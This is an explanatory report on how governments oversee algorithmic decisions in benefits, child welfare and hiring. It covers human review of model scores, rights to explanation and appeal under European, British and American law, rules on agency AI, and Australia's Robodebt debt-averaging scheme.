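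Reviewers can also make a model's output less accurate. When bankers had the biased model, the applicants they chose repaid an average of 110 points for every 100 lent, compared with 120 for those the model recommended. This comparison probably overstates the model's performance, because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes another experiment, in which involving a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

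In recruitment, human review has sometimes reduced bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how equally a hiring process treated women and men, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who reviewed the recommendations raised the score to 0.791, and recruiters who ignored them and searched by hand reached 0.813. The fairest searches came from recruiters who had looked at the recommendations first and then searched by hand.

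Training may help too. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for subconscious bias. The improvement might fade in the months after an official takes such a test.

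### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether officials catch a model's errors in real cases. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine learning tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If a child scores 18 or more for predicted risk of removal from home, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", though staff can still close the case if a supervisor agrees.

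The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. Most were only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided in 11,802 referrals.

Staff took notice of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

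Staff found it harder to reject scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that the tool should not have labelled, a real but modest difference. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation anyway because of what the caller had said.

A score is "wrong" here if it differs from the one the model would have produced with correct data. Staff could catch such errors because the county's database still showed them the true records. They would have been much less likely to notice a model that used accurate records unfairly, as the Dutch tax authority's model did with nationality.

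### What an override rate proves

If officials regularly overrule a model, they evidently have the power to disagree and use it. The override rate alone can't show whether they disagree in the right cases. Suppose a share e of the model's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers overrule a share c of the wrong ones and a share d of the right ones. Then:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)d

The table applies this to three invented reviewers, each of whom receives 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong.

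| Reviewer | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| Checks the records | 140 | 40 | 18% | 100 |
| Overrules at random | 36 | 144 | 18% | 308 |

The second and third reviewers override the model at the same rate, but one halves the number of errors and the other adds more than a hundred. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be approving everything or the model may seldom be wrong.

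To measure how often reviewers catch a model's errors, an agency needs cases in which it knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes the same point about bias, which nobody can judge without knowing what the outcome would have been without it. The agency could add files with planted errors to the queue, provided nobody acts on the results. It could also have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's score or the first decision, though both officials might make the same mistake.

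Asking reviewers how much they rely on the model does not reliably show how often they follow it. In the Commission's experiment, participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the other participants.

### Evidence, time and authority

The Commission's participants had little chance of catching an error because they saw only the facts that the models could use, such as age and income, with the AI's grades beside them. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, which is fair for reviewers with nothing else to consult. The Allegheny staff, who had the caller's account and the original records, did better. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to decide without one, so agencies should have trainees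 decide some cases unaided.

Evidence does little to help reviewers who have no time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice. An agency can check for this by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors on busy and quiet days.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject "mandatory" labels. They still rejected some, although the requirement may have discouraged some staff. But formal permission may not be enough. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Commission's participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

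The interviewees also worried that they got no feedback on whether decisions had been right. In child welfare, a home visit will usually reveal that an investigation was unnecessary, but staff who wrongly close a case may find out only when someone calls again. Staff who hear only about unnecessary investigations could learn to dismiss too many warnings. Reviewing a random sample of closed cases would give them some feedback on wrongly closed ones.

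### Whether to show the reviewer the score

Allegheny County displays its scores, while the DWP hides its own from the officials who check Universal Credit advances. Hiding a high score keeps it from prejudicing the official. It also makes the official's decision better evidence of whether the model was right, because the model did not directly influence that decision. An agency needs this independence if it uses the decisions to measure precision or retrain its model.

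However, a reviewer has to see a score to notice that it makes no sense. The score may also contain information that the reviewer would otherwise miss. In Allegheny, the share of investigations that led to services or concerned a family whose case was already open rose from 37% before the tool to 44% afterwards, though other changes could have contributed.

Allegheny's tool did not show the facts behind each score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had summarized those facts, but that they might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

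Whether to show the score probably depends on the task. An official checking whether Maria was paid twice in one month can settle the question with a payslip, so her score adds nothing. Hotline staff have to predict what will happen to a child, which no document can settle, so a reliable score is worth showing. Even then, they could record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then record any change. This would take longer, but the county could see how often the score changed decisions and, from later outcomes, whether some of those changes were improvements.

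### From search results to a job in Barcelona

Even if an agency knows how its model treats different groups, later steps can change the result. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and shortlists candidates from the results. The employer makes the final choice. TalentClue's matching method is secret, so it is unclear whether the platform uses machine learning.

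Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000–24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

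An audit of total hires alone would have missed the gaps in better-paid and full-time work. The hiring figures are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect results from employers.

Some disparities shrank at later stages of hiring, and others grew. The youngest applicants had the lowest shortlisting rate, but hiring rates differed less by age. Candidates from other EU countries were 0.57 times as likely as Spanish candidates to reach a shortlist and 0.39 times as likely to have their details forwarded to an employer. The audit reports an even larger forwarding gap for people from outside the EU, but its figures are inconsistent, because a forwarding rate of 0.077% among 242 people would be less than one person.

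The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both women's and men's rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too.

Scarcity can also widen gaps between groups even when reviewers make no mistakes. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, relative differences between groups can grow without limit as places run out. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and the top category contains 45 from A and 5 from B. The agency serves these people first, then fills any remaining places by lot from everyone else. With 100 places, it would serve about 63 people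 from A and 37 from B. With 50 places, it would serve 45 from A and 5 from B.

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of each disparity came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but Barcelona Activa kept no record of when they did so, which search terms they used or why they rejected anyone. Without those records, nobody can work out how often analysts corrected the platform's results or made them worse. The data include no candidates aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. If the search excluded them, an analyst reviewing the results could not have added them back.

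## What people are told and what they can challenge

If an official misses a model's error, the person affected may still point it out, but only if they know enough to object and someone has a duty to listen. Jobseekers in Barcelona, for example, could not ask an analyst to reconsider a search they did not know about.

Maria, the cleaner whose employer reported two months' wages at once, could in principle dispute the wage data, her score, the decision to investigate her, or the final decision on her claim. Most appeal systems cover only the final decision. If the agency refuses her claim because of the doubled wages, an appeal should expose the mistake. But if the doubled wages only raised her score and the official refused the claim over a missing tenancy agreement, the payroll error would stay on file and could raise her next score.

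Dutch parents had this problem, and so do American officials who appeal the loss of a security clearance. European farmers are in a better position because they can usually dispute a satellite reading before it costs them anything.

### Hearings and matching in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. Recipients must get timely notice of the reasons and be able to speak in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. An impartial official must then decide using only the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, so a risk score that was not presented there cannot support the decision. But the hearing does not cover why the agency investigated one recipient rather than another.

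The court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk of a wrong decision, along with the value of extra safeguards. A model's measured precision would be useful evidence of that risk. If four in ten flagged people were entitled to their money, an agency would struggle to argue that it could safely stop payments before a hearing.

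The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers certain computerised comparisons of federal records with other records to check benefit claims. Before an agency cuts a benefit because of a match, it must normally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to dispute it. The person has 30 days to respond if the programme's own rules do not set a time limit.

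Verifying income includes checking the amount, whether the person had access to the money, and when. The last check would expose the kind of wage averaging that Michigan used. A similar British law would have stopped HMRC from suspending Child Benefit first and asking for evidence afterwards. However, the Act applies to comparisons between sets of records, so it may not cover a model that scores claims using only one agency's records, even though a score is usually weaker evidence than a match.

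An appeal hearing may not examine the calculation behind a decision, as a dispute over home care in Idaho shows. The state gave adults with developmental disabilities an annual care budget under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It set the budgets with a statistical formula derived from past cases. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal district court found that the formula produced unreliable results and violated due process. People could appeal against their budgets, but they received nothing that would let them challenge the formula's results, and hearing officers did not examine those results, the most likely source of error.

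Nurses in Arkansas used to judge how many hours of home care people needed, until the state replaced their judgement with a rule-based system that sorted people into groups. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the system because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change when it made the new rule. The people who sued therefore did not have to prove that the system had miscalculated anyone's hours, but the department remained free to adopt another algorithm after giving proper notice.

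### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An introductory passage in the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as something a law could authorise.

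An agency might argue that its model only produces a score and that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

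The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender did not have the information to explain it.

The court's second important ruling covers what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually used so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling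 her how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable method.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the customer is entitled to an explanation of any discrepancy between the real profile and the result that Dun & Bradstreet gave her. An agency therefore can't satisfy the CJEU's ruling with a plausible explanation that does not match what its model actually did.

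Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person makes the decision. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for the relevant high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, claimants probably can't rely on it before then.

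### Britain's new rules

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit and has since relaxed it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

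These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. When judging this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so they could narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

A separate duty to have a process for handling data protection complaints took effect on 19 June 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

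Other British laws are more useful to someone whose claim an official refused. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for them. People can also ask to see and correct their personal data, whether or not a computer made the decision. But Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets government departments withhold a risk classification used to detect fraudulent claims on public money, if disclosing it would stop the system working effectively. A claimant may therefore be able to correct the doubled wages without seeing the risk score they produced.

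### Whether a fraud referral counts

If a model refers a claim to an official, who refuses it, the refusal will probably fall outside the rules on automated decisions, provided the official genuinely reviews the file. The choice to refer the claim is harder to classify. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (March 2026) warns that organisations that misidentify the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one example, a hospital uses a risk prediction to decide how urgently to treat patients, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO counts this as automated decision-making, although doctors presumably treat the patients afterwards.

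By the same reasoning, sending a claim for investigation because of its score could count as an automated decision if the delay or investigation affects the person significantly enough. The table shows how that test and the similar European one might apply to earlier cases, including one from outside Europe, but no court has confirmed these answers.

| Case | What followed the flag or match | Would the automated-decision rules probably apply? |
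|---|---|---|
| DWP advances | An official checked the request, with a median delay of one day if approved | Probably not in most cases |
| Dutch childcare benefit | An official checked the claim, and some new applicants waited months for payment | Probably, for the selection |
| Swedish parental allowance | The highest scores led automatically to an investigation | Only if an investigation is a significant enough burden |
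| HMRC travel check | Staff suspended payments, often without checking payroll records | Only if the staff's role was a formality |
| Michigan unemployment benefit | The system could issue a fraud finding and a fine | Yes |

Even a one-day delay to an advance could be significant for a claimant with no food. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* points out that a decision with little effect on most people may seriously affect someone already at risk.

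The *SCHUFA* ruling is of limited help to benefit claimants. It does not bind British courts, and it concerned a score that one company sold to another. A benefits agency that runs its own model can explain the score itself, so the gap in protection is smaller. The DWP also hides the score from its officials, which weakens claimants' case for having it explained, because officials can't draw strongly on a score they don't see. The referral itself may still influence them.

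The rules may also miss some simple systems. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft leaves out systems that only apply rules set by a human, such as one that declines a type of payment card. A literal reading would exclude Michigan's system, which did great harm by applying written rules. The ICO also says that the rules can cover systems without complex algorithms or AI, so it should make clear that the exclusion does not cover benefit decisions.

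Agencies still have duties when a decision falls outside these rules. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology group and a law firm, says that other data protection and public-sector rules will often require openness and human review, and that the review must be timely, meaningful and competent. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so two people with similar referrals could have different rights.

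### One refusal, three notices

Suppose Maria lives alone and earns £700 a month. The monthly income limit is £1,000 for one person and £1,500 for two. Her employer reports £1,400 for March, so the agency refuses her claim. These figures are invented.

| Type of notice | What it tells Maria | What she can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Refused: code 27, income" | The refusal, but she has to guess which income figure is wrong |
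| Counterfactual explanation | "Had your March income been £1,000 or less, the claim would have passed" | The recorded income, because she knows she earns £700 |
| Evidence and legal rule | "Your employer reported two payments of £700 in March. The limit for one person is £1,000 under regulation 12" | Whether both payments belong to March, and whether the agency applied the right limit |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have changed the result. The one in the table helps Maria, but the agency could just as truthfully have told her that the claim would have passed if two people had lived in her home, which would have taught her nothing about the wages. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that there is no way to ensure that the counterfactual a person receives is the one that reveals a data error.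 It recommends the simpler remedy of asking people to confirm their records. If the agency had shown Maria her wage record before deciding, it could have avoided the dispute.

Huang and Grote find counterfactuals more useful for exposing discrimination. If changing only someone's race would have reversed the decision, that person has good grounds to demand a review. But a model might treat a white woman and a Black man the same as a Black woman, and favour only white men. Changing either race or sex alone would then leave a Black woman's result the same, and only changing both would reveal the discrimination. With n yes-or-no characteristics, the number of possible combinations to test is:

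2ⁿ − 1

A counterfactual can change one or more of a person's characteristics, which gives 7 possible combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An agency that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose an unhelpful one. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test several counterfactuals of their own, with a caseworker's help.

Even this would not expose every unfair pattern. If the DWP's model does not use nationality, as the Independent Monitoring Authority concluded, changing only a claimant's nationality would not show why the model flags foreign nationals more often. Finding the cause would require data on many people.

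A notice that gives the evidence and the legal rule lets people check whether the stated facts justify the outcome in law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a tool built to check this for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. A language model translates the legal rules and the agency's explanation into logical statements. A program called a solver then tests whether those statements, the facts of the case and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies the rules involved in the conflict.

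In one case, the agency told a person living alone in San Diego that it had ended their benefits because their gross income exceeded the limit. The hearing record showed $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The tool correctly accepted the explanation. But the sentence the researchers quoted from the notice gave none of these figures, so the claimant could not have checked the sum from it alone.

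Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the tool on 50 cases and on faulty versions of them, made by reversing the outcomes while keeping the explanations. It classified about 98% of both sets correctly. But this was an easy test, because a letter that approves a claim on the grounds that the income is too high contradicts itself. Real faulty notices are more likely to contain a wrong figure or overlook an exception. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that their method reveals legal violations in explanations that seem reasonable, but they created the violations they tested it on. The tool was also less reliable at identifying the relevant rules, especially on income.

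The tool would probably accept the agency's refusal of Maria's claim, because £1,400 is more than £1,000. It could be more useful against a bad rule. If the law requires proof of intent before a fraud finding, the tool should reject notices like those Michigan's system issued on the basis of an unanswered questionnaire alone.

None of the three notices tells Maria why the agency investigated her. The best notice for her would give the evidence and rule behind the refusal, and say separately that a model had selected her claim.

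### Secrecy and the alternatives

Agencies argue that explaining a model would help fraudsters evade detection, which is a reasonable concern when claimants supply the facts themselves. Huang and Grote add that already advantaged people may be best able to exploit an explanation. Repeated queries could also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Limiting the number of queries per person would help, but a gang with 200 false claims and five queries for each could still run 1,000 tests.

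But agencies can disclose a lot without revealing how to avoid detection. Telling Maria what her employer reported does not help a fraudster, because a fraudster already knows their real income. An agency could show people the evidence against them while keeping the model's weights and threshold secret. It might occasionally need to withhold evidence too, such as to protect an informant. The Dutch tax authority even told claimants why its replacement system had picked them.

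The Public Law Project wants agencies to have a legal duty to tell people when they have used an automated tool in a decision about them, and how they used it. It argues that people can't contest the use of a tool they don't know about. The DWP could tell claimants and still keep hiding the model's role from officials if its computer added the information to the letter after the official had decided. A fraudster would learn that the model had flagged a claim, but not why.

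Some information may be too sensitive to give claimants even after a decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU said a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much of it the person may see. National law can't deny access just because a trade secret is involved. A similar closed review of a fraud model would let a judge check an agency's claim that disclosure would do harm. The judge in the *SyRI* case had no such evidence to examine.

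In a closed review, the claimant can't correct mistakes in evidence they never see. A judge might accept that the doubled wages were a sensible warning sign without realising that Maria had been paid only once. The agency should therefore give her the factual evidence, even if only the judge sees the model. The judge would also need independent technical help, since the agency may have the only experts who understand the model.

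Group complaints can reveal patterns that no individual could prove. Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, people can ask a suitable non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. If an agency claims that 40% of its flags are correct, one wrongly flagged person would not disprove that. But if only 50 flags in a random sample of 200 were correct, instead of the expected 80, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

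A charity's clients are not a random sample of the people an agency flags, because those with sound claims are more likely to seek help. To estimate how often the model is wrong, the charity would need the agency's own results for everyone it flagged, or for a random sample of them. A court or regulator could order the agency to provide these figures without names or the model's weights or thresholds. Fraudsters could learn the model's error rate from the figures, but not how to avoid being flagged.

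## Duties on agencies and the accountability of officials

The right to challenge a decision helps people only after a model has affected them. Several governments have therefore told their agencies to test, document or disclose their models, ideally before using them. These rules matter less if nobody can enforce them or if officials who break them face no consequences. Australia's long investigation of Robodebt provides the best evidence of what happens to individual officials.

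### The American test for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies how to manage AI. Its director, Vought (2025), set out the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

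A system is not automatically exempt because a person makes the final decision, but the agency can use that fact to argue for an exemption. Suppose a federal agency's model flags Maria's claim and an official refuses it because of the doubled wages. The agency could argue that the wage record was the principal basis for the refusal. However, her score was the principal basis for opening the file, which is also an action and could delay her money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels its hazardous-waste model high-impact even though inspectors keep their discretion.

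Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, prefers to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she said this would be a much easier line to draw. This test would also cover many systems with little influence, so agencies might need lighter duties for those.

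Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also invite feedback and, "when appropriate", offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

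Requiring a signature is useful, since HMRC had no single senior owner for its travel check. But the memorandum sets no maximum error rate and does not require a control sample. An agency could find that most of its model's flags were wrong, decide that this was acceptable and still comply. Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency simply for skipping the tests.

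Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and review the waiver every year.

The memorandum does not cover AI used in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI. Software used to monitor staff on classified networks would therefore normally be exempt. A civilian agency's monitoring of staff on an unclassified network might not be exempt, because the list of presumed high-impact uses includes decisions about discipline and dismissal.

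### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the systems that lacked them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed systems and withdrew four others from use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. But the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither answered nor published updated inventories.

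Some agencies' assurances did not match their own records. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. EPA's hazardous-waste model still did not meet every requirement.

Agencies can also avoid the duties by changing a system's label. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which may well be right for general office software. Across the government, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled roughly 430 of them (12%) high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies decided they did not meet the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow".

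The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to convene such a board by July 2025.

Federal hiring shows how much depends on the definition of high-impact AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. That is reasonable if the AI only summarises applications that staff read anyway. But if it ranks 1,000 applicants and staff read only the top 50, its ranking is the main reason the other 950 get no further.

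In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OMB's guidance does not fully address privacy risks, such as models revealing personal data. OMB did not comment on GAO's two recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

### Europe's AI Act and benefit fraud

The EU's AI Act is a law that outside authorities enforce, unlike the American memorandum. It imposes duties on whoever uses a system it classes as high-risk. A public body must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. It must also register its use in an EU database and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

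A public body must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must describe which groups the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national authority of the results. An agency that builds its own model also takes on the supplier's duties, such as checking the training data for bias and documenting how the model works.

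The Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, but it does not name benefit-fraud detection. A model that recommends stopping a payment is clearly covered. No court has settled whether a model that only selects claims for checking is covered too. An agency might argue that such a model evaluates suspicion, not eligibility, but that argument is weak when the check is meant to find out whether the claimant is entitled to the money.

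The agency might instead rely on an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work. The exemption does not cover any listed system that profiles people, as a fraud score for an individual claimant does, so fraud models like those in the Netherlands and Sweden would probably be high-risk. A model that ranks factories for inspection probably would not be, because the Act's list mostly concerns decisions about people.

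The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties and the Act's right to an explanation until 2 December 2027. Agencies may have longer for models they already use, since the Act as passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers systems that make or assist administrative decisions, whether they use machine learning or written rules. Before using one, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data, the decision it affects and the people concerned.

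Each answer about risk earns points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, data quality and privacy protection. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, its raw score falls by 15%. The final score determines the impact level and the duties that come with it.

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
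|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Not required | Can be automated | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one source | Can be automated | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one source | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two sources | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

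Suppose a system that refuses benefit claims scores 58%, which would put it at Level III. Good answers about safeguards reduce the score to 0.85 × 58%, or about 49%, and the system drops to Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The deduction doesn't make a refusal any less hard on the claimant, so it would be safer to use the raw score to decide whether a person must make the final decision.

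Departments answer the questions themselves, which gives them some room to choose a convenient level. But they must publish the results, so outsiders can dispute specific answers. The directive also requires departments to test for bias before use, monitor outcomes afterwards, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### Britain's transparency records

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. A record names the tool's owner and describes its purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024, through guidance rather than an Act of Parliament. Departments had published 125 records by April 2026, but no one has published a count of the tools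 that should have one, so the share of tools covered is unknown.

The record for the Universal Credit advances model appeared more than three and a half years after deployment. Departments do not have to stop using a tool if its record is missing, and people cannot appeal to a regulator against redactions.

British public bodies have a statutory duty to consider equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached it by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's trade secrets did not excuse the police. This duty is stronger than the transparency standard because a court can enforce it if someone brings a case.

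The table shows how the four sets of rules would probably treat two kinds of system.

| Rules | Trained model that picks claims for fraud checks | System that applies written rules, like Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Covered, with extra duties if it is a principal basis for action | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk | Not covered |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered |
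| UK transparency standard | Covered if its influence is significant | Probably covered |

The American and European rules exclude systems that follow only human-written rules. Agencies could check human-written rules under ordinary administrative law, but the harm in Michigan and Australia shows that agencies do not reliably do this.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income recorded by the tax office. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but if someone could not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

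Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$550 in each. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × A$900, or A$450, each fortnight. Her debt over the 13 fortnights comes to A$5,850, although she was entitled to the full amount she received.

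An annual average gives the correct fortnightly income only for someone whose pay hardly changed, and the pay of people who claim unemployment benefit has usually changed. The department expected them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Expecting this was unlawful because the government had to show that a debt existed, and an annual average could not establish what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

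### Warnings and the courts

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled repeatedly that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions or change the scheme. The decisions were not public, so other people with similar debts could not easily use them. A Senate committee recommended that year that the government suspend the scheme, but it did not.

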